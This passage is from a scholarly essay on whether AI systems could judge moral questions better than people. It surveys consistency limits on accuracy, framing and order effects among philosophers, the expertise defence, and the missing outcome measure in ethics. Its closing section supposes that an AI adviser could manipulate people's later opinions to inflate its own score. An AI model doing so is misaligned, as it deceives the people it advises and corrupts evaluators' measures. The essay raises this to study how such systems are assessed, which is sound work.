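Participants in the business school experiment wanted to earn money, and refusing the model cost them about 40 cents on average, so it was a mistake by their own standard. The studies of moral decisions have no comparable measure. In Bigman and Gray's scenarios, the researchers wrote the good outcomes into the story, and participants who disliked the machine's decision may have cared about more than the outcome.

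A person might refuse to let a machine make a moral decision for at least three reasons. She may underrate it because it is a machine, which would be a bias like the one in the forecasting experiments. She may think certain decisions belong to people, or to the particular people they affect. Or she may think the machine is pursuing the wrong aim. All three reasons lead to the same answer on a questionnaire that asks only whether a machine should decide.

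Experiments that vary the values behind a decision can identify disagreement about aims. Myers and Everett's studies do this most clearly, because people also trusted human advisers less when those advisers used utilitarian reasoning. Some of the reluctance is therefore an objection to a moral theory that people associate with machines rather than a mistake about accuracy. People could still be wrong about which theory a particular AI system follows.

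The lower trust in AI advisers that remained could be bias or a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar adviser, since one agreeable answer from a machine may be weaker evidence of shared values than the same answer from a person. Antoniou's experiment in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) distinguishes people who avoid an algorithm because they doubt its ability from people who dislike it and would avoid it even if they thought it equally able. Her participants evaluated answers to economic questions, but the same method could work for moral ones.

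Studying people's views about who should decide requires a different comparison. Bigman and Gray's study of machines limited to advice helps here, because someone who thinks people should decide can still welcome a machine's advice. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) tested the conflict more explicitly in three experiments, in which people had to weigh keeping control of financial and romantic choices against getting a better outcome. Someone who knowingly accepts a worse result to keep control may value making the decision herself, just as a patient may refuse a treatment that her doctor correctly thinks would help.

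A stricter test for moral decisions would give every participant the same verdict with the same reasons. It would separately vary whether the verdict comes from a person or a machine, and whether it is advice or a final decision. It should also include a human with no standing, such as a foreign official ruling on a local dispute. If participants rejected the official's ruling as firmly as the machine's, their objection would probably be about authority. If they accepted the official's advice but rejected identical advice from the machine, bias against machines would be more likely, though they might still have reasons to trust the official more.

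Even that experiment couldn't show that the people who rejected the machine chose a worse moral judge. In the airline task, anyone could check the model's error against the passenger figures. When a machine gives moral advice, a seemingly blatant mistake may only be a verdict the reader disagrees with. If an AI adviser recommended a shorter sentence for a remorseful thief, a strict retributivist might trust it less, while someone who thinks punishment should only prevent harm might trust it more. Data on outcomes would not show which of them had reacted correctly.

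## Testing moral confidence without knowing the right answers

Step 3 of the argument is that the causes of experts' poor forecasts also affect moral judgments. In the forecasting studies, experts were inconsistent, got little useful feedback and were overconfident. Psychologists can measure calibration only when they know the right answers, as Oskamp did for his 25 questions. Nobody has an answer key for whether it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, so nobody can count how often people who are 90 per cent sure about such cases are right.

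But people sometimes contradict themselves, and that can be enough to prove that they are too confident.

### What a reversal proves

Suppose a hospital asks a doctor the same yes-or-no question on two days, such as whether a certain patient should get the only available kidney. If he says yes on Monday and no on Thursday, and nothing relevant has changed, one of his answers is wrong. Let *d* be the share of questions on which he reverses himself. In those pairs, exactly half of his answers are right. In the other pairs, at best all of them are. So

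accuracy ≤ (1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × ½ = 1 − *d*/2

A doctor who reverses himself on 20 per cent of the questions can be right at most 90 per cent of the time. If his average confidence is 95 per cent, it is at least five points too high.

This limit can be well above a person's actual accuracy. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will reverse himself on half the questions, which gives a limit of 75 per cent, although he is right only half the time. Like an audit of noise, the test doesn't detect consistent mistakes. An inquisitor who condemns every suspected witch never reverses himself, so his limit is 100 per cent. The test can therefore show that someone is overconfident, but passing it doesn't show that his confidence is deserved.

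The same reasoning works when someone answers the same question many times. If a doctor chooses between the same two patients 20 times, picking one 17 times and the other three times, he can be right at most 17 times, or 85 per cent of the time.

Disagreement among experts also limits how accurate they can be, even when no one knows the right answers. If two ethicists give opposite answers to 30 per cent of questions, their average accuracy is at most 85 per cent. On any single question, the share of a group that is right can't exceed the share that gave the more popular answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), asked several hundred people with graduate degrees in philosophy about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as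 a side effect of saving them. About 60 per cent agreed, so no more than about 60 per cent can have been right. If they had all been 90 per cent sure, their average confidence would have been at least about 30 points too high.

Disagreement between people tells us less about any one of them than a person's reversal of his own judgment does. The philosophers who are right about double effect may have excellent reasons for their confidence, but we can't tell which ones they are from the arithmetic of disagreement. When one doctor contradicts himself, we know that he in particular was overconfident.

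### What the limit assumes

The proof assumes that the question has one right answer and that no difference between the presentations affects it. Either assumption can be false. If two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney, a doctor who picks one on Monday and the other on Thursday hasn't made a mistake. A change of wording may also convey new information. Some psychologists think that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which is better news than "400 of the 600 will die".

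A moral relativist thinks that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or culture. She will reject the argument from disagreement, because on her view two ethicists with different standards can both be right. But she can still accept the argument from reversals if the doctor's standards were the same on both days. To reject that argument, she would have to say that his standards changed between Monday and Thursday, or that whatever he feels at the moment is right for him. In that case he was never wrong, but his confidence on Monday did not predict what he would think on Thursday.

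Expressivists think that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. On a simple version of this view, moral judgments can't be accurate or inaccurate, so the limit on accuracy doesn't apply, and a reversal shows only that the doctor's attitudes are unsteady. But many expressivists want to account for moral truth and error, as Simon Blackburn tries to do, and if they succeed, they can presumably use the limit too. Even on the simple version, a patient would have reason to complain if his chance of a kidney depended on the day of the week.

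People can also change their minds for good reasons. The limit still holds, because if the later answer is right, the earlier one was wrong. But the limit applies to the average of the two answers, and if the doctor spent Tuesday reading about transplants, his answer on Thursday could be much better than that average. It therefore matters whether people who reverse themselves learned anything between the two answers.

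### The same dilemmas a week later

Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked them again about a week later. Between 8 and 20 per cent switched sides, depending on the dilemma. The average was 14 per cent, so average accuracy across the two rounds could be at most 93 per cent.

The researchers then asked most of the same people a third time. People who had changed sides were more likely to change sides again, whereas their new answers should mostly have lasted if they had changed for good reasons. In fewer than a fifth of the reversals, people said that thought or discussion had changed their minds. Such self-reports are not very trustworthy, but both results suggest that most of the reversals didn't come from reflection.

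Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's judgments about dilemmas in which killing one person saves five were about as stable as their judgments about the items on either of two standard moral questionnaires. The comparison is useful because these dilemmas are strange, and judgments about them might have been unusually unstable.

A study of a more realistic choice found similar results. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. In the larger study, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents,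 time on the waiting list, ability to work and weight.

When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, each person gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time. On the controversial pairs, each person gave their more common answer between 86 and 90 per cent of the time on average, so their average accuracy on those pairs can't have been higher than that. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. The samples were small, and many people dropped out before finishing.

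Haste doesn't seem to explain the instability. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 or 10 for the others. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, and found that people's choices were least stable when the two patients came out nearly equal on those weights. These may be hard cases in which people make mistakes, or ties in which neither choice is a mistake. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would still care about the result, but the limit on accuracy holds only if one choice was better.

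The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more than models of different people, which agreed about 74 per cent. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person came from the method. When the researchers invented a judge who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of that judge's sessions agreed only 88 per cent of the time.

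In six studies with 719 participants, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people could even reverse which of two actions they treated as morally better when only the form of the question changed.

### Saving 200 or letting 400 die

The best-known reversals involve wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option when the question gave the number of people who would be saved, but only 22 per cent did when it described the same outcomes as deaths.

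Sinnott-Armstrong has argued from such results that people shouldn't trust a moral intuition without a further argument to support it. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the effects are too weak to show this. She collected studies in which changing the wording or order of moral questions had changed people's answers. The share of people giving a certain answer differed between versions by about 20 percentage points on average, so she concluded that about 80 percent of the judgments would have been the same either way. She suggested that intuitions were therefore probably reliable enough to trust until people find a reason not to.

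The 80 per cent figure is not an estimate of accuracy, because the people who gave the same answer in both versions may have been consistently mistaken. It may also overstate stability, because most of the studies showed each version to a different group. If a change of wording moves ten people in a hundred from yes to no and another ten from no to yes, the totals stay the same although 20 people have changed their answers. The difference between the groups is therefore only a minimum for the number of reversals. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) make a similar criticism in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, and add that Demaree-Cotton left out many published studies. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four kinds of framing effect by showing both versions to the same people, and concluded that their results strengthened the case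 against reliability.

However, Demaree-Cotton's average left out the comparisons that found no effect. McDonald and colleagues' results are also weaker than the famous disease example suggests. They pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations in studies that compared separate groups. Journals tend to publish striking results over dull ones, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22. If opinion is about evenly divided, an effect of 0.50 is a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two wordings, and 0.22 is about nine.

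| Judgments | Inconsistency | Accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one to save five, a week apart | 8–20% changed sides | 90–96% |
| Kidney pairs that people agreed about | Usual answer 99% of the time | 99% |
| Kidney pairs that people disagreed about | Usual answer 86–90% of the time | 86–90% |
| Moral questions with changed wording, uncorrected | At least 20% would change | 90% |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | At least 9% would change | About 95% |

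These limits allow someone to be 95 per cent sure about a typical moral question. That person might still be overconfident, but the corrected framing effect wouldn't prove it. The limits are tight enough to matter mainly for controversial questions, where people have other reasons to be unsure.

### Professional philosophers

Moral philosophers have spent years thinking about hypothetical cases, but the order in which they see the cases can still affect their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order for philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and found effects of similar size in all three groups across all the cases. One pair compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer your own. According to Demaree-Cotton's summary, 38 per cent of philosophers judged the two equally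 good or bad in one order and 25 per cent in the other, a shift of 13 points. The shift was 19 points for the other academics and 11 for people outside universities.

The 2015 study gave philosophers a better chance. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question.

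Every participant judged a switch case, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, and a pushing case, in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path to save five. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated the switch case 3.2 on average if they saw it first and 4.2 if they saw it second. The midpoint was 4, so the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad. The order made much less difference to the pushing case (5.5 and 5.2).

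The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and the study was big enough to detect even a fairly small difference. Reflection didn't reduce the effects either, although participants in the reflection group spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases. Among 99 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally when they saw the switch case first, and 56 per cent did when they saw it second. This shift was larger than that of other philosophers, but the difference could have been due to chance.

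The philosophers also judged versions of Tversky and Kahneman's problem. When the options were described by how many people would die, 79 per cent chose the gamble. When they were described by how many would be saved, 32 per cent did. If one option was right whichever way it was worded, at most about 56 per cent of the philosophers chose it. But both options would save the same number of people on average, so a philosopher could reasonably call them a tie. A tie would excuse either choice, but it wouldn't explain why the wording affected the group's choices so much.

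Some results didn't replicate. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the cases in one order endorsed the doctrine of double effect afterwards, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw them in the other order. The order had apparently changed their principles as well as their verdicts. In the 2015 study, the difference was small and in the opposite direction (59 and 62 per cent). But only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few to settle whether the earlier result was a fluke.

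Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found another bias. They used a story in which a traveller called Jim can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among people without philosophical training, 53 per cent said that Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19 per cent said that they would be obliged to if they were in Jim's place. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9 per cent saying that Jim was obliged to shoot and 36 per cent saying that they would be. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a bias, because readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and these might matter morally. But that doesn't clearly explain why the change of perspective affected philosophers and other people in opposite ways.

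A related experiment found that a clean smell in the room also influenced philosophers' moral judgments, again in the opposite direction from other people's. This evidence is weaker, because McDonald and colleagues cite a review that found such surroundings had smaller effects than many psychologists had claimed.

### Whether people know when they are unsteady

The evidence so far shows that people answer inconsistently. To show overconfidence, researchers also have to ask people how sure they are of the answers they later reverse. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't ask this, and Boerstler and colleagues only inferred how difficult people found each choice.

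In a 2010 study of order effects, the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright recorded how confident people were in their judgments about philosophical cases. Their judgments about clear cases hardly changed with the order in which the cases were presented, and they tended to be less confident about the cases on which their answers did change. So confidence seems to be some guide to how stable a judgment is. A person who is surer that killing for fun is wrong than about how to allocate kidneys is probably right to be. Her confidence could still be too high in both cases, just as a weather forecaster can know which days are most likely to be rainy and still overstate the chance of rain on all of them.

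Schwitzgebel and Cushman found less self-knowledge among philosophers. About 40 per cent of them said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems and double effect before the experiment, but the order of the cases affected these philosophers at least as much as the rest. There were too few philosophers in the comparison to rule out a modest advantage for those with stable opinions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman said the result surprised them, and they still doubted that the order would change the verdict of someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most influential papers on the trolley problem.

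Researchers could test moral confidence directly and cheaply. They could ask people for a verdict and a percentage confidence on 50 moral questions, repeat the questions two weeks later, and compare average confidence with 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the share of verdicts that changed. If average confidence were higher, people would be overconfident about those questions, assuming each has a right answer.

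### Where intuition becomes skilled

Step 3 also depends on whether people could have learned to make good moral judgments. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau compared experts who perform well, including chess masters, astronomers, weather forecasters and livestock judges, with experts who perform badly, including clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and court judges. He thought their tasks explained most of the difference. The experts who perform well mostly judge things that stay fairly constant, face similar problems repeatedly, and find out how they did, whereas the others mostly judge human behaviour and seldom get clear feedback.

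Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, distinguished *kind* learning environments, in which feedback is accurate and plentiful, from *wicked* ones, in which it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for detecting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

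Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition (regularity and prompt feedback) fit these examples well. They concluded that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions have been met. Asking about the task and how the person learned it is a better guide. They also warned that professionals may be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. Kahneman later gave the example of psychotherapists, who see at once how a patient responds to a remark but rarely find out whether a different treatment would have worked better in the long run.

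A philosopher who judges trolley cases gets plenty of feedback from colleagues, sometimes within seconds, but it only shows whether they agree with her. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game even if other players liked the move. So philosophical training probably makes people better at spotting ambiguities and anticipating objections, since colleagues can point out the ones they miss. It is much less clear that training makes their first reaction to a case more accurate.

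### The expertise defence

Many philosophers reply that studies of students and online workers are weak evidence about trained philosophers, which is known as the expertise defence. Tobia and his co-authors point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's, not just different, and in particular less subject to irrelevant influences.

Jonathan Weinberg, Chad Gonnerman, Cameron Buckner and Joshua Alexander challenged the defence in 2010. They argued that long training often produces no skill, that skill in one task seldom transfers to another, and that philosophers don't get the kind of feedback that chess masters learn from. They considered whether philosophers might have better concepts, better theories or more practice with thought experiments, and found little evidence that any of these protects intuitions from bias.

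Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, replied in 2011 that the burden of proof fell on critics who think philosophical training is useless, rather than on philosophers. He argued that a philosophy education, much like a legal one, teaches people to read a case carefully and work out what follows from it, and that nobody would question physicists' verdicts because first-year students get physics problems wrong. He also held that philosophers judge cases with the same abilities people use in ordinary judgments about real cases, not with a special faculty called intuition.

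His demand was reasonable, but it is easy to meet for any particular bias, because researchers can run the same experiment on philosophers. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* makes this point and suggests that the expertise defence may only have postponed the problem. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found are direct evidence about philosophers, at least for trolley cases and a few other puzzles. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), by Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, found that even among people with verifiable expertise in the free will debate, personality was still related to judgments about whether people can be free if everything they do has prior causes.

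The evidence is mixed. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. This gives Williamson some support, but such a slight advantage justifies far less confidence in a first impression than a chess master can have.

In their 2005 book *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout criticise philosophers for testing theories of good reasoning against their own considered judgments. Clinicians and admissions officers also had considered judgments about how to reason, and simple prediction rules did better. Bishop and Trout would rather judge a way of reasoning by its results, and they would give up a philosopher's intuition about what counts as justified if the results conflicted with it. This is persuasive for beliefs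 about parolees, because prediction rules have a record of success there. No rule has a comparable record in ethics, so there the argument serves only as a warning about relying on intuition.

The best case for moral intuition comes from Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. In a 2014 paper, *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, he argues that emotions belong to a learning system that forms expectations, compares them with what happens, and adjusts, rather than being crude alarms that reason has to overrule. An experienced driver feels uneasy about a car ahead before she can say why, and a person with long social experience can similarly sense that a remark would humiliate someone. Railton thinks this may also explain some puzzling judgments about trolley problems. People who recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge may be responding to what they have learned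 about the sort of person who would be ready to do it.

If Railton is right, the comparison with parole interviewers is partly unfair, because people get far more feedback in ordinary moral life than interviewers get in a parole office. A child who breaks a promise sees her friend's disappointment within minutes, and she has thousands of such experiences before she grows up. People can become skilled this way at noticing distress, bad faith and broken trust.

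But the feedback consists of other people's reactions, which may be wrong. A boy who grew up in a slave-owning family also had prompt and regular feedback. His parents and neighbours approved when he gave orders to enslaved people, who had good reason to hide their anger from him. The same process that taught him not to cheat his friends could have made him feel entirely at ease with slavery.

Railton's argument therefore supports some moral intuitions much more than others. A nurse who senses that relatives are bullying a dying patient into a decision has seen many families and often learned later what was going on. An official deciding how much weight to give people born 200 years from now has no such experience and will never see how they react.

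## The missing outcome measure in questions of value

Step 4 of the argument is that a machine can judge moral questions more reliably than people do, or that somebody could build one that does. The main objection is that moral questions have no outcome measure, so there is nothing to score a machine's or a person's verdicts against. Recht explains how much the success of formulas depends on having an outcome to score, using an argument that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

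### Why the best forecast is the group's rate

A parole board might have to forecast whether each prisoner will stay out of trouble, with the same few recorded facts about every man. The outcome *y* is 1 if the man stays out of trouble and 0 if he doesn't. The forecast *p* is the estimated probability that *y* will be 1. Before anyone makes a forecast, the board chooses a scoring rule *S*(*p*, *y*), which gives the penalty for forecasting *p* when the outcome is *y*. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins.

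Two men with identical records must get the same forecast, because the forecaster can't tell them apart. The board can therefore sort the men into groups with identical records and find the best forecast for each group separately. If *q* is the share of a group who stay out of trouble, the group's average penalty is

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

The best forecast is the value of *p* that makes this sum smallest. It depends only on the scoring rule and the group's rate.

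The Brier score penalizes a forecast *p* by (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the man stays out of trouble and 0 if he doesn't. If 70 of 100 men with identical records stay out of trouble, a forecast of 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.09 for each of those 70 and 0.49 for each of the other 30, which averages 0.21. A forecast of 1 would average 0.30, and 0.5 would average 0.25. If a fraction *q* of the group stays out of trouble, the average penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), so the best forecast is *q*.

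Nobody knows that rate before the outcomes are in, so an actuary uses the rate among earlier men with the same record. This works as long as the future resembles the past. If it doesn't, Recht points out, the clinician can't forecast reliably either. He concludes that on the narrow kind of question Meehl asked, statistical rules beat intuition almost by definition once everyone agrees to score forecasts by their average accuracy. He calls this *metrical determinism*, because the choice of metric determines the best procedure. *The Irrational Decision* (Recht, 2026) traces how mathematicians came to define rationality so that every decision is a statistical question of this kind.

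His conclusion is a little too strong. The derivation shows that nobody who uses only the recorded facts can beat a forecaster who knows the group's true rate. It doesn't show that a table based on limited past cases will have the rate right, and it doesn't cover a judge who knows additional facts. An interviewer might divide the 100 men into two groups of 50, with 45 men staying out of trouble in one group and 25 in the other. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 for the two groups would lower the average penalty from 0.21 to 0.17. The doctors in intensive care may have had this kind of advantage over the scoring systems. So researchers still had to run the comparisons to learn how rarely experts' extra knowledge is enough to beat an actuarial forecast. But every comparison needed a recorded outcome, and without one the rate *q* is undefined.

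### Two panels and two best rules

A hospital could try to work around this by using people's verdicts as the outcome. Suppose it wants a rule about whether doctors may stop tube-feeding a permanently unconscious patient at the family's request, and it has 100 past cases with identical entries in its records. Since nobody can look up whether stopping was permissible, the hospital asks a panel of its doctors to read the full files and counts a verdict of "permissible" as a positive outcome. The doctors approve 70 of the 100 requests. By the same arithmetic as before, the best forecast for the next such case is 0.7, with an average penalty of 0.21.

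If the hospital had recruited its panel from disability-rights groups instead, the panel might have approved only 30 of the requests. The forecast of 0.7 would then have an average penalty of (0.7 − 0.3)² + 0.21 = 0.37, and the best forecast would be 0.3.

| Forecast | Penalty with the doctors' verdicts | Penalty with the other panel's verdicts | Penalty if both panels count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
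| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Changing the panel turns the best forecast in the table into the worst, although nobody has learned anything about when it is right to stop feeding a patient. The best forecast is 0.5 if the panels count equally and 0.6 if the doctors get three times as much weight. The hospital can't use statistics to decide which weighting is right. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that statistical decision theory takes the planner's goals as given. By choosing a panel, the hospital decides whose view of an unconscious patient's life should count, which is the kind of normative judgment the rule was meant to replace.

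The scoring rule can contain a value judgment too. If the hospital thinks wrongly stopping treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing, it should stop only when the probability that stopping is permissible exceeds 75 per cent. Even the doctors' figure of 70 per cent would then lead it to continue. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the same figure would lead it to stop.

Sorting cases into groups also raises the moral question of which characteristics should count. A parole board can use later convictions to measure how much accuracy it lost by leaving age out of its table, but a hospital has no similar way to check whether it should have counted a patient's age.

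The hospital's rule might still predict the doctors' verdicts better than any single doctor could. It would then succeed at forecasting opinion, much as Goldberg's rule succeeded at forecasting hospital diagnoses. A moral realist, who thinks moral questions have right answers whatever anyone believes, could add that one of the panels is closer to the truth. If so, one of the two rules is better, but the hospital would need a way to find out which panel to believe.

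### How to recognise a moral expert

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that people face much the same difficulty when they choose a moral adviser. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she gave the example of two weather forecasters with different theories. Anyone can find out which is more reliable by going outside to see whether it is raining, and people can similarly judge cobblers by their shoes. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, give different answers to moral questions, and a person has to decide which of them is right more often by using her own moral judgment, which isn't an independent check.

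In a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) adds that people therefore tend to see moral insight in those who already agree with them. Pierson said in the interview that, as a result, someone with poor moral judgment will probably choose an adviser who shares her mistakes, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good guide. Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on which moral theory is correct.

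The lack of an outcome measure for questions of value is a problem for the expertise defence, which, according to Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, often relies on a comparison with mathematics and physics. But outsiders can see whether a physicist's predictions come true, and *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* observes that people become sceptical of technical experts whose claims turn out to be false.

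The missing check may also help explain why moral deference seems odd. McGrath compares a man who turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction with a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is immoral. The vegetarian seems much stranger. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath treats this as a problem for realists, who should expect some people to be better than others at discovering moral facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers that moral deference seems suspicious because people see it as deferring to someone no better placed than themselves. If that is right, someone who rejects a machine's moral advice may do so because he lacks evidence that the machine is an expert, rather than because he is prejudiced against machines.

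McGrath leaves open the possibility of moral experts. She thinks that ethics differs from weather forecasting only in degree, and that people get some feedback on their moral views. Unrest, for example, is some evidence that a society is unjust. McGrath also argues that ordinary observation can count against a moral belief. If you think a practice is seriously wrong, and then learn that a neighbour you consider a good person engages in it, you may reasonably become less sure that it is wrong.

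These checks are weak and not fully independent. A tyranny can be quiet because people are afraid, and the neighbour's conduct is evidence only if you have judged her character correctly. Phillips (2020), reviewing McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, finds the argument persuasive but notes that the neighbour's conduct bears on the moral belief only through the assumption about her character. McGrath warns that such reasoning can mislead when a society doesn't recognise that a practice is wrong, because otherwise decent people take part in it and their decency makes it look acceptable.

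### Value judgments in medicine and science

Some philosophers think the contrast with science is exaggerated. McClimans and Slowther (2016), in *Moral expertise in the clinic*, discuss critics who say that an ethicist can't tell the other members of a hospital committee that they are wrong, the way a physicist can tell a student. One critic asks what experience could settle the dispute over abortion. McClimans and Slowther reply that experts in medicine and science rely on value judgments too.

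One of their examples is a 2003 study of adults in Toronto who had become deaf before they learned to speak. They reported a better quality of life after receiving cochlear implants, electronic devices that provide a sense of sound. But this doesn't settle whether a health system should pay for implants. Hearing itself may make life better, or deaf people may lack support, in which case spending the money on implants could leave them with even less support.

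Values also affect how much evidence is enough. McClimans and Slowther cite the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist needs to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. They apply this to an American committee that assessed the anthrax vaccine. The committee had too little data on long-term side effects but did not think this uncertainty outweighed the benefits. Researchers with doubts about the war in which soldiers needed the vaccine might have given the uncertainty more weight.

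All this seems right, but it doesn't help step 4. The Toronto study's outcome measure was the patients' own reports, which researchers could have used to compare a surgeon's forecasts with a formula's. The question of what the health system should pay for had no outcome measure, and asking doctors rather than ethicists would not have provided one. McClimans and Slowther describe expertise as less about getting things right than about giving recommendations that make the underlying values explicit. An ethicist or an AI system could be an expert in that sense, but their openness about their values wouldn't be evidence that those values were right.

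### Coherence and agreement

Comparing moral judges without an outcome measure requires a substitute. Philosophers often rely on coherence, especially in the form of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person starts with her considered judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that fit them, and revises both until they agree.

A judge whose views contradict each other must be wrong somewhere, but a judge with coherent views can be wrong too. McGrath objects that someone can apply reflective equilibrium perfectly and still reason badly, because the result depends on the starting point. Phillips gives the example of someone whose considered judgments include a duty to kill at random now and then. She might make all her beliefs coherent and still not be justified in holding them.

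Phillips is less convinced by the objection when a whole community does the reflecting. If its members start from their best judgments and those are mistaken, he regards this as bad luck outside their control, so their beliefs can still be justified. This is a good defence against a charge of carelessness, but step 4 compares how often judges are right, regardless of how careful or unlucky they were.

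Machines can also outscore people on tests of coherence for reasons that have little to do with moral insight. For example, a formula that approves every request never contradicts itself. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes assessing AI systems by structural conditions rather than by comparison with human answers, so that the assessment doesn't assume people are right. But a system could presumably meet these conditions and still have badly mistaken values.

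Agreement among experts is more informative, provided they are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If three ethicists each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they each answer only 20 per cent correctly, the majority will be right about 10 per cent of the time. Yet any two of them will agree on 68 per cent of the questions in both cases (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so the rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether the ethicists are usually right or usually wrong.

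The assumption that experts err independently may also be false. In *Malleable Morality*, Simana (2023) argues that the judgments of moral experts who advise governments may come mainly from intuitions that respond, often subconsciously, to the social setting. If a government consults five bioethicists from the same professional culture, they may all make the same errors.

Even universal agreement might have a cause other than the truth. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) observes that people's moral views often look more like products of private interest, culture or biology than recognition of moral facts. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that if evolution would have given people the same moral beliefs whether or not they were true, people have reason to doubt those beliefs. Koon (2021) thinks these arguments are fairly secure, provided people should adjust their confidence to evidence about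 how reliable their own thinking is.

Pierson and Gibert suggest that philosophers may also disagree more than the evidence warrants, because they advance their careers by defending new views and objecting to accepted ones. Choosing experts by their qualifications doesn't solve the problem. Singer's criteria for moral expertise are sound reasoning, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main theories, relevant factual information and time to reflect. McGrath replies that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory ethics course would meet them, and that professors who meet them far more fully still contradict one another.

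Agreement with people is an especially poor test of whether a machine is better than people. If human verdicts are the standard, every disagreement counts as the machine's mistake, so the machine can at best match people. Scoring a machine by the considerations that people raise has a similar limit. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that leading AI models could write marking schemes for moral cases that covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written schemes. The models can evidently identify most of the considerations that people raise, but a good point that no person had thought of would not have raised that percentage.

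### Reflection, later opinion and persuasion

McGrath suggests a more promising substitute, which is to see whose views people come to share after thinking more. If you and I disagreed about ten moral questions, and I later came to agree with you on eight, I have some reason to think you are right about the questions we still dispute. This resembles Meehl's count of a clinician's successes, except that my later opinion takes the place of the outcome.

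The record is worth less if the adviser influenced my later opinion. A manipulative friend could get the same eight out of ten by wearing me down, just as the typhoid doctor got an excellent record by spreading the disease. An AI adviser that takes part in people's reflection could also affect its own score. Researchers could reduce this problem by using the later opinions of people who had never heard from the adviser. They could also test whether an equally skilful case for the opposite view would have convinced people just as well. But people who start with different values may reach different conclusions however long they reflect. Researchers would then have to choose whose reflection counts, as the hospital had to choose a panel.

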